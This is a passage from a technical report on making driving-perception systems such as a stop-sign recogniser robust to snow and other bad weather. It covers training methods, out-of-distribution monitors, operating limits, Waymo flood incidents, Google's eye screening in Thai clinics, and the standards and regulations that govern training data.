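Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found a smaller advantage in snow when they repeated the comparison with five training runs per method. In the heaviest snow, all three versions scored about 76%, while the classifier trained only on clear signs scored below 70%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also narrowed, from over 30 percentage points to about 20. Training on random values of δ did about as well in snow as searching for the worst one, and took much less computation.

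In the heaviest rain, the classifier trained only on clear images scored 57.9%. The step-by-step search raised this to 62.8% with training rain as heavy as the test rain, and to 70.2% with mild training rain. A developer therefore cannot assume that the most severe training images are best for severe weather. AugMix, which blends several generic image edits, scored 29.7%, far worse than using no remedy.

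These experiments used tiny images, small networks and weather from film-effects software. The generator had to imitate the output of that software, which is probably much easier than imitating real snow. But real recordings give some support to the idea of learning from milder weather. The 3D detection study used clear weather and real light snow for training, and clear weather and real heavy snow for testing. The new method beat the earlier one by 7 to 9 points in the heavy snow.

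Another group of methods, called alignment, trains a detector so that a second network cannot identify the weather in an image from the detector's internal features. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that this has brought only limited gains in object detection. Objects fill a small part of most images, and distant stop signs fill an extremely small part, so the training mainly makes the features of the backgrounds alike across weather conditions.

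### Training on clear weather alone

Some researchers try to make a detector robust without any real or simulated images of the missing conditions. In *Simulating Distribution Dynamics*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector only on clear daytime images. During training, they blurred the network's internal features and added noise to them in eight steps, to roughly imitate gradually worsening conditions, and the network learned to adjust to the change. The table compares the detector's mAP50 with that of an ordinary Faster R-CNN of the same size.

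| Test condition | Ordinary detector | Method of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.481 | 0.584 |
| Clear night | 0.344 | 0.431 |
| Foggy day | 0.320 | 0.412 |
| Rain at dusk | 0.260 | 0.397 |
| Rain at night | 0.124 | 0.243 |

The new detector scores higher than the ordinary one in all conditions, including on clear days, so part of its advantage is unrelated to weather. On a clear night it keeps 74% of its clear-day score, close to the ordinary detector's 72%. The method helps much more in rain at night, where the new detector keeps 42% and the ordinary one 26%, though even the new detector loses more than half its score there.

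The choice of network mattered as much as the training method. With a newer design, the Swin transformer, the same method scored 0.531 on clear nights and 0.334 in rain at night. The company should use such methods if they are easy to add, but a detector whose score still drops this much in rain at night needs training images from those conditions.

### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

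In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measure how much simulated weather a detector tolerates before it first fails, whereas an ordinary test measures how often it fails at a fixed level of bad weather. Their software takes a clear image and adds a weather effect, raising its intensity from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. At each step it compares the detector's output with its output on the original image. The failure point for that image is the first intensity at which the predicted class changes or the bounding box moves too far. The score is the average failure point over 100 images, so higher is better.

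| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Of these effects, snow made all four detectors fail earliest, so the company would know to look at snow first. The test also needs little computing power, since a desktop computer processed 57,400 images for the four detectors in 11 hours.

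Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the average failure point as a safety limit, so that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on above 70% fog. This limit is much too high, because the failure points have a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If they follow a bell curve, the detector fails on half the images before 70% fog and on one in twenty before about 40%. A safety limit should be based on the earliest failures.

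The percentages also don't correspond to fixed conditions on a real road. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that someone has to match them to physical measurements, such as visibility in metres or millimetres of rain per hour. A fog simulator like Mohamed and Huang's would help, because its user sets the visibility directly. Snow is harder to match, because the software does not seem to increase it smoothly. In these tests, every detector's confidence fell sharply at the first 2.5% of snow and then climbed back.

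The darkening result could give false reassurance. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work effectively at night, but darkening a daytime photograph does not reproduce a real night. The method also compares a detector's output only with its own output in other conditions, so a detector that mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement in both clear weather and fog counts as robust.

Pettersen and Zhu used the same test to check whether training on simulated weather helps. A student racing team had trained a detector to find the cones that mark a track, then trained it further on simulated bad weather and extra cone images. Its average failure point rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, with the largest improvement for sun flare, from 65% to 92.5%. But in snow, the original detector reached 72.4% and the best of three retrained versions only 69.7%, even though the retraining and the test used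 the same simulation software, which should have favoured the retrained versions. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the decline in snow.

### Whether a list of conditions can ever be complete

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, argues that collecting examples of every unusual situation does not work. He told Tech Brew that "the long tail is so darn long" that a car keeps meeting new situations, such as a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Olson wants cars to reason about unfamiliar situations, as a new teenage driver can despite having seen very little. Berghoff and colleagues similarly argue that training data cannot cover every possible input and that larger datasets alone will not make these systems safe.

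Both points are correct, but neither is a reason to leave out snow. Developers could not have anticipated the disco ball, but they can list a country's ordinary weather from its climate records before taking any photographs. Olson is also more worried about situations that require reasoning about human behaviour, and thinks general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with strange objects. Finding a half-covered stop sign doesn't require such reasoning and depends mostly on having training examples.

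A list of ordinary weather conditions has one entry for snow, but wet snow can stick to the left or right half of a sign, freeze into a grey crust, or slide down and hide only the lettering. The company could fill all 60 cells of its grid and the recogniser could still encounter a sign unlike any in its training set. The company therefore also needs to decide where the recogniser should not operate, and what the car should do when the camera's view is too poor.

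## Limiting where a system is used and detecting when it cannot see

The company can stop its recogniser from operating in snow rather than widen its training data. A recogniser that switches off finds no stop signs, but the driver then knows to watch for them. How well this works depends on how the company imposes the limit.

### Limits in the manual, the software and the sensors

The cheapest way to limit use is a warning in the owner's manual, such as "Do not use in snow". The warning does not stop the recogniser from running in snow, so it works only if the driver has read it, remembers it when it snows and switches the system off. Someone who borrows or rents the car has probably never opened the manual.

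With an enforced limit, the software itself switches the recogniser off, for example whenever the outside temperature is below 3°C and a weather service reports snow nearby. Neither reading comes from the neural network, so the gap in its training cannot affect them. But the readings are only indirect evidence of whether snow is hiding the signs. Wet snow can cling to a sign for a day after the sky clears. The company could keep the recogniser off until the temperature has stayed above freezing for twelve hours, but customers would then lose it on many days when the signs were clean.

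Engineers can write rules limiting operating conditions more easily for a car than for a neural network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that they can state a vehicle's operating conditions in terms of position, speed and weather. However, they often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the inputs a component should handle. No simple sensor reading shows when too little of a sign is visible, so the software has to infer from the camera image itself that the recogniser cannot handle it.

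### Where to set an enforced limit

A rule that switches the recogniser off in all snow is simple, but it also applies to light flurries that do no harm. To set a more precise limit, the company needs to know how bad the weather can get before its recogniser fails. The failure points that Pettersen and Zhu measured are a start, but they cover one effect at a time, not mixtures such as fog at dusk.

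*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) maps the combinations of weather and light in which a detector still meets a required F1 score for vehicles, keeping the road scenes and the detector fixed. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Software could use such a map to enforce limits on the conditions in which the system operates, provided the car can measure weather and light on the same scale as the map.

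F1 is a poor requirement for stop signs because it treats misses and false alarms alike. A recogniser with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 has an F1 of 0.81, and so does one with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.95. The first misses 30 of every 100 signs, while the second misses 5. The company should set its limit by recall and check precision separately.

A less drastic option is to keep the recogniser on in snow but lower its confidence threshold, so that it reports faint detections it would discard in summer. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover lost recall. It gives a statistical bound on the share of objects missed and reports the resulting increase in false alarms. This approach can help only with signs that the network detects weakly, because changing the threshold cannot recover a sign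 for which the network produces no box. Setting the thresholds also requires labelled images of each kind of weather, and real collections are small. Foggy Driving, one of the collections mentioned in the study, has 101 images.

### How out-of-distribution detection works

Out-of-distribution detection methods identify inputs that are unlike a system's training data. The software that does this is often called a monitor. It runs alongside the recogniser and assesses the image as a whole rather than looking for signs in it.

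One of the simplest monitors appears in Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. A large pretrained network turns each training image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the image looks like. The monitor averages these vectors. For each new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the new vector f and the average m:

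score = (f · m) / (|f| |m|)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and it falls as they diverge. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the company's clear training images have the average vector (3, 4). A new clear image with the vector (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96. An image of light snow with the vector (24, 7) scores 100/125, or 0.80, and one of heavy snow with the vector (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60. A threshold of 0.85 separates the clear image from the two snow images.

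In practice, the scores of clear and snowy images overlap. Suppose that clear images average 0.90 and snowy ones 0.75, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that a car approaches 1,000 stop signs in a year, 50 of them in snow, and that the monitor checks one image on each approach. The table gives the expected results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Alarms in snow | Snowy approaches without an alarm | False alarms in clear weather |
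|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 42 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.85 | 49 | 1 | 151 |

If the recogniser finds only 30% of signs in snow, it misses 35 of the 50. When alarms and misses are independent, about 18 of those misses come without an alarm at the lowest threshold, 6 at the middle one and 1 at the highest. Moving from the middle threshold to the highest therefore adds more than 25 false alarms for every miss without an alarm that it prevents. That may be acceptable if the alarm is a chime, but not if the car brakes to a halt each time. Even with a chime, a driver may learn to ignore the alarms, since three-quarters of them are false at the highest threshold.

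Researchers usually summarise a monitor's performance with measures that do not depend on how common snow is. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. In this example it is 0.98, which sounds nearly perfect but is compatible with every row of the table. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones, and here it is about 9%. Before choosing a monitor, the company would have to convert such figures into alarms per year on its customers' roads.

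A moving car also checks many images of each sign. At ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require the score to stay low for two seconds before the alarm sounds. This removes brief glitches but delays the alarm when the driver may need that time.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the aim as making the system safer without reducing its availability. It also criticises evaluations that treat every perception error as equally dangerous. A monitor for the stop-sign company should be judged mainly on how it performs as vehicles approach junctions, because a missed alarm on an empty straight road does little harm.

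### Detecting unfamiliar weather in driving images

Keser and colleagues used 12 real and synthetic datasets to compare four large pretrained models, combined with several measures of how typical an image is, against seven existing methods. In the main set-up, the monitor learned what was normal from the Cityscapes training images, which contain no heavy rain or snow. The pretrained models identified unfamiliar images, including images with changed weather or lighting, better than the existing methods.

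This is encouraging for the company, because the monitor needs no access to the recogniser's internals and learns its scores from the clear images the company already has. However, choosing the threshold required a small sample of unfamiliar images, so the company would need at least some pictures of snow.

Keser and colleagues name Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to Cityscapes scenes, as one of their unfamiliar datasets. The streets and the camera stay the same, so the monitor cannot flag the foggy images by detecting a different city. It could, however, flag them by detecting traces of the simulation software, which images of real fog would not contain.

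Keser and colleagues also used the monitor to remove unfamiliar images before another network labelled the objects in the remaining ones. The more images they removed, the better that network performed on the rest. The monitor had therefore picked out images likely to cause errors, as well as images that merely looked odd. A car cannot skip a difficult stretch of road, so the benefit depends on what the car does instead.

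Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use separate detectors for unfamiliar objects and for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. To test the two together, they added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of hazards lying on the road. They report strong performance and note that no benchmark previously existed for detecting whole-image changes in networks that label every pixel.

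A monitor that checks whether the whole image resembles the training data can miss snow on a single sign. On a sunny day after a thaw, the road may be dry while one shaded stop sign is still crusted with snow. A sign 40 pixels across fills less than 0.1% of a high-definition frame, so the snow barely changes the image as a whole. A detector for unfamiliar objects might flag the sign, but it might equally classify it as something familiar, such as a patch of snow or the back of a sign.

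Some benchmarks give a monitor a better score if it ignores the weather. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes "full-spectrum" tests, which count images with a changed appearance as familiar and only new types of object as unfamiliar. These tests suit a classifier that should keep working when an image is blurred. But a monitor that scores very well on them could be useless for a recogniser that fails in snow.

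### Low confidence and poor visibility

Low confidence scores are a poor substitute for the monitor, because the recogniser gives no score to a sign it misses completely. Mahin and colleagues' detectors missed people in this way at night. Low scores are also routine in good weather, because every sign first appears as a few distant pixels.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images avoids both problems, but it does not measure how well the camera can see. On a bright morning after snowfall, a sharp picture may still look unlike anything in the training set. In dense fog, the camera may see almost nothing, yet the image will look familiar if the company has trained on plenty of fog. Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases so that a type of weather no longer counts as one once developers have trained on it. Adding blizzard images to the training set can therefore stop the monitor from raising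 an alarm in a blizzard, even when snow hides the signs entirely.

Software that detects degraded visibility has to measure visibility directly. It can check how much contrast remains at a known distance, how many pixels have reached their maximum value, or whether a patch of the picture stays unchanged while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. Tesla's degradation detection system, the subject of the US investigation, is software of this kind. The stop-sign company needs both kinds of software, since its recogniser can fail on a sharp picture of an unfamiliar winter scene or a poor picture of a familiar scene.

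### What happens after the alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the driver or the car has time to respond. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second. A driver who is watching the road and takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 50 metres before braking. If the product lets the driver look away, and they need 10 seconds to put down a book and understand the situation, the car travels 333 metres.

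Braking adds a distance of v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. This is 79 metres on a dry road with firm braking of 7 m/s², and 222 metres on packed snow, at perhaps 2.5 m/s². The attentive driver needs 129 metres to stop on the dry road and 272 on snow, and the driver with the book needs 555 on snow. If the monitor takes two seconds to sound the alarm, each stopping distance increases by 67 metres.

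In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a warning that sounds when the hazard comes into view is too late even for the attentive driver at this speed. The warning has to sound when the fog begins, which is usually well before the hazard. Similarly, the stop-sign recogniser cannot warn about a sign it has missed, so the alarm should sound when the snow begins, perhaps several junctions before the sign.

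Slowing down helps if the recogniser finds signs late. Suppose it detects them in snow only from 50 metres, and the driver again takes 1.5 seconds to react. The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is the solution of

1.5v + v²/(2 × 2.5) = 50

which is 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. If the recogniser never finds the sign, slowing only gives the driver longer to see it, and in a driverless car nobody is watching.

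A driverless car therefore needs its own fallback. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor compares the outputs of several perception models and excludes any that are inconsistent, so that the car can continue on the rest. A separate fallback path detects objects from their geometry, and emergency braking remains available. The comparison works well when one model breaks down, but it would help little if the models were all trained on the same clear images, because they could all miss the same snowy sign and agree with one another. Detecting objects by geometry could stop the car from hitting a post, but it would probably not identify the sign on the post as a stop sign.

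As a last resort, the car can stop. This is usually safe on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be hit from behind. To stop safely, the car needs somewhere to stop and enough working perception to get there, so it has to start the manoeuvre before its perception fails completely.

### Waymo in snow and floods

The robotaxi company Waymo combines wider training, enforced limits and its cars' own sensors. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), it said that its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was extending the system to snowier weather. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. This is equal to less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles it reported in total, but the number of examples matters more than their share, and those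 snow miles could easily include thousands of snowy junctions.

Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. According to Waymo, the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and slows the car when its tires lose grip. Each car also shares its weather measurements with the rest of the local fleet. Waymo says it sets guidelines on when cars operate in local conditions. The statement gives no failure rates in snow, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the system works there.

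On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood in San Antonio swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the water and its software slowed it down instead of stopping it.

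Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Waymo owns the whole fleet and applied the change on the day of the incident. The stop-sign company has sold its product to thousands of drivers and could not act so quickly unless their cars accept remote updates. An enforced limit like Waymo's also does not repair the underlying fault. The final remedy was still under development in May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

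Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026, after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. The incident shows that a stationary car can be a hazard or a nuisance to others, and that a limit imposed after the streets have flooded comes late. It does not show that the April restrictions had failed, because they were aimed at faster roads.

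Days later, Waymo acted on a forecast and suspended rides across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing a severe storm, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably inconvenienced riders less than it would have on an ordinary day. A company whose product switches off whenever it snows would inconvenience its customers all winter.

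### Google's eye screening in Thailand

An earlier case from medicine shows how serious the drawbacks of refusal can be. Google tested software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes eight months of visits to 11 Thai clinics, where researchers watched nurses use the software and interviewed them.

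Google's software for checking eye scans had learned from high-quality images, and its designers made it reject any image below a set quality. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of the images failed the check, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed a healthy eye.

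Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, trace the problem to a conflict between the software's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with limited resources could produce. Rejecting a dim image was safer than guessing, and patients could still get a diagnosis. But the thresholds suited the conditions in which the training images were taken better than those in which nurses worked. Beede and colleagues argue that such systems need to be trained to handle differences in lighting, as experienced clinicians can.

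*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger trial of Google's approach in Thailand, which included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and a specialist checked every image. The trial referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, poor eyesight or unusable images, so this figure is not a rejection rate.

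During the clinic study, Google changed the process so that eye specialists reviewed images the system rejected as unusable, alongside each patient's records, before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

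## What standards and regulations require of training data

Some rules from standards bodies and regulators cover which situations training data should include and what records the developer should keep. Others set fixed performance tests for the finished car, and the tester never looks at the training images. A recogniser trained only on clear days and sold for year-round use would break most of the data rules, though few of those are legally binding on the company. The performance rules are binding on carmakers, but passing the tests may not require any training on snow.

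### Industry standards for road vehicles

Older vehicle safety standards deal with faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. A recogniser that misses a snow-covered stop sign has no fault in this sense, because every component is working as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448 in 2022 to address such cases. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead a system without faults to behave unsafely. In this example, the triggering condition is wet snow stuck to the sign, and the unsafe behaviour is driving through the junction without stopping.

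ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces the risk from known hazards by improving the design or restricting its use, and tests widely to find unknown ones. In a country with snowy winters, snow is a known hazard, and the company has to show that the remaining risk from it is acceptable. It cannot do this with clear-weather tests, so selling the recogniser for year-round use would not comply. But ISO 21448 sets no minimum number of snowy images, and the company could comply without any if the recogniser reliably switched off whenever snow might be hiding signs.

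ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and deals with data more directly. Under it, the developer writes requirements for a dataset, then designs, collects, checks and maintains it, much like a physical part of the car. The developer checks, among other things, that the data is complete and representative and that the test data is independent of the training data. One requirement might be "at least 300 stop signs partly covered by snow at each of four light levels". The company's clear-weather dataset would fail that requirement, but the company writes its own requirements and could leave this one out.

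UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to a recogniser that only assists a supervising driver. Koopman, who described the yellow raincoat problem, led the drafting. The developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600 lists many topics that the argument must address, including training data and the conditions of use, but it does not set a minimum level of performance. A competent assessor would reject an argument that used clear-weather test results to support a claim that a driverless car was safe in winter.

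All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A carmaker could require its suppliers to follow them, and a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to avoid coverage gaps. It requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system. The provider must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. A set of clear-day images would fail these requirements if the intended purpose included driving in snow.

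How much Article 10 would achieve depends on how regulators interpret "representative". A random sample of a full year's driving is statistically representative even if it contains only a handful of snow-covered stop signs. The requirement that data be complete for its purpose is closer to a requirement that it cover the conditions of use, so a regulator who wanted more winter images would do better to rely on that.

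Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, however, because the AI Act lists the laws on approving motor vehicles in Section B of its Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 10 is not among them. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's data requirements into account when writing future rules under the vehicle laws. The preamble to the 2026 regulation states that those laws are expected to include matching requirements "in due course", but gives no date. The same regulation moved machinery to Section B, but the Commission's new rules for AI in machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

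The 2026 changes also postponed the requirements for systems that the Act does cover directly. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. Google's eye-screening software would probably belong to the second group if Google sold it in the EU. From August 2028, a lack of dimly lit retinal photographs in its training data could therefore breach Article 10, unlike a lack of snowy stop signs in a car's training data. If a product was on the market before its deadline, developers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as its design stays the same.

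The European Union also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The preamble excludes software intended solely for user assistance or convenience. A company whose recogniser only displays a symbol on the dashboard might try to use this exclusion, but that would be much harder if the car braked in response to the recogniser, because the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people.

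### The traffic sign profile on NIST's website

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Its website hosts *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023), which applies the framework to give guidance for cars that drive themselves without supervision at least some of the time. Carlton and Eshete label the document "Version 0.0" and refer to it as a thesis.

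The profile is guidance, not a NIST standard, even though it appears on the website. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) explains that such profiles apply the framework to a particular setting and that the framework prescribes no template for them. NIST (2025) describes its use-case page as a place for examples of how other organisations build on the framework. Following the profile is voluntary, but a company that claimed to follow it could be held to that claim.

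Carlton and Eshete state that a sign recognition system's knowledge "is limited to the training data". They expect that data to include the signs of every region the car may travel through. If it doesn't, they say, developers should document the gap and tell users. Developers should also record which data they excluded and why, and note any differences between the test settings and where the car will operate. A company that had filtered snowy images out of its dataset would have to write down its reasons, which might lead someone to question the decision.

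The profile's advice on bad weather is weaker. Carlton and Eshete score each risk by adding its likelihood and impact ratings, and only risks that score 5 or more need a response plan. The table shows three of their scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System misreads a sign because of weather, vandalism or age | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4 | Watch |
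| System does not recognise a sign held by a construction worker | Possible (2) | Major (3) | 5 | Mitigate |
| A tree or other object hides a sign | Likely (3) | Major (3) | 6 | Mitigate |

A company that copied these scores would need a plan for trees but not for snow. This makes little sense in a country with snowy winters, where a recogniser trained on clear days is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data. With a likelihood of "certain", which is worth 4, the score for snow rises to 7, the highest possible. Carlton and Eshete explain that likelihoods may vary by country and that developers may need separate scores for each region. The published table is a starting point, and a company that adopted its numbers without considering its own roads would be misusing it.

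Carlton and Eshete recommend combining the camera with stored sign locations to handle signs hidden by objects. This would also work for signs completely covered in snow.

The profile also calls for sign recognition to perform more than ten times better than a human driver. It bases this target on a survey in which 57% of respondents would not fully trust a self-driving car even if it were ten times better. The target has no separate minimum for each condition, so a system could meet it overall while performing poorly in snow. The profile's list of relevant laws and standards omits ISO 21448 and UL 4600, which already existed and are more useful for this problem than the map-format standards it includes.

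### Speed-limit recognition in the EU

The EU requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the limit. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical requirements and tests. It also allows a supplier to have its system approved separately from any particular car.

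The annex to this regulation, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires makers to design the system to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions". The system must meet the requirements on any public road in the EU. Read literally, this includes Finnish roads in winter, so a camera system trained only on clear days would not comply if it often misread signs in the snow.

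A test drive may not reveal a gap in the training data, because it measures performance only in the weather the tester encounters. If a car correctly reads 196 of the 200 speed-limit signs it passes on a dry day in June, the result is good evidence that the system works in June but provides none about its performance in January.

The car can also use a digital map to find the speed limit. The map could give the right limit where the camera missed a sign, so a good result does not necessarily mean that the camera's training data was adequate. Using a map is sensible for safety, because the driver needs the correct limit, whatever its source. However, the map will be wrong at temporary roadworks if nobody has updated it, and then the camera has to read the sign.

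The regulation covers speed limits, so a system that recognises only stop signs is outside it.

### Braking for pedestrians in darkness in the US

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, includes darkness as its one adverse condition. The rule, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires cars and light trucks to avoid hitting pedestrian test dummies in both daylight and darkness. The dark tests are run with low beams and with high beams, and ambient light at the road surface must be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon.

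A pedestrian detector trained only on daytime images might well fail these tests, since the best detector that Mahin and colleagues tested missed a larger share of people at night than by day. But FMVSS 127 does not require training on night images, and a carmaker could also pass by adding a thermal camera or better headlights.

The other test conditions are favourable. The road is dry, the air temperature is between 0°C and 40°C, and there is no rain, snow, or fog or smoke that affects visibility. In daylight, testers also avoid driving towards a low sun. These limits make the results repeatable. Snowfalls vary, so a carmaker could dispute a failure in one. But a system could pass every test even if its training data included no rain, snow, fog or glare. The fatal crash in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla happened in reduced visibility, which these tests leave out.

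The compliance date is also uncertain. Most carmakers have until 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have another year. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that an industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since the following month. In March 2026, the US Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. The 2029 date stands unless the department adopts that change. Earlier amendments, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected the test in which a pedestrian appears from behind an obstruction but left the main requirements largely unchanged.

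### The UN regulation on automated driving

A United Nations forum adopted rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

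The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Individual countries can also decline to apply it. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

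The UN regulation relies on fixed tests much less than FMVSS 127 does. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, run a safety management system and report on how its cars perform in use. The regulation emphasises these more than "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UL 4600 takes a similar approach, but under the UN regulation a government authority decides whether the safety case is good enough.

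A driverless car that used the company's recogniser should not get approval for winter driving, because the manufacturer would have no evidence that the recogniser could find snowy stop signs. The car could get approval for dry roads in daylight if it could also recognise when it was about to leave those conditions and respond safely. The official who reviews the safety case may never find the gap in the evidence if they accept an overall figure of 98% and don't ask for the miss rate on partly covered signs. The regulation also applies only to cars that drive themselves, so it would not cover a recogniser sold as driver assistance.

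### Paper compliance and untested weather

A company can satisfy many data rules without making its product any safer. It could state that its recogniser is not intended for snow, record the lack of winter images as a known limitation, and print a warning in the owner's manual. These steps would follow the NIST-hosted profile's advice to document gaps and inform users, and would make the clear-day dataset look representative of the intended purpose. Drivers who had not read the manual would still use the recogniser in winter. ISO 21448 and the AI Act's article on risk management make this approach harder because both require developers to consider foreseeable misuse.

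Counting images can also mislead. A company could meet a target of 5,000 snowy images by filming only motorways, which have no stop signs. An inspector would have to check what the images showed as well as how many there were.

Performance tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork. They also catch failures whatever the cause, including a dirty lens or a planning error, which good training data would not prevent. But carmakers know the tests in advance and can train their systems on the same dummies and scenarios. A small number of runs is also limited evidence. If a car avoids the dummy in 20 independent runs out of 20, its true failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and the runs put no limit on its failure rate in other conditions.

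It would be better to base the tests on what the company claims. If the company sells its recogniser for winter use, testers should drive it past real stop signs in winter and report the winter and summer results separately. If the company excludes snow, testers should check that the recogniser switches off when snow begins to hide the signs. Data records would still be useful, because testers cannot try every combination of conditions and the records show which ones the developer left out. The UN regulation leaves more room for this approach than the other rules described here, but officials would have to ask for such tests.

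Monitoring cars after sale can find gaps that both the records and the tests missed, but the company has to look for them, because a missed sign does not appear in any error log. It can, for example, compare detections across seasons. If customers' cars detect a stop sign at a junction in July but drive through in January without detecting it, either someone has removed the sign or the recogniser fails to detect it in winter.

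## When a gap in the training data is negligent

Few of the rules on training data bind the stop-sign company, so if its recogniser contributes to a crash, general law will usually decide whether the company has to pay. In the US and other common-law countries, an injured person can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They can also sue over a defective product, sometimes without proving that anyone was careless.

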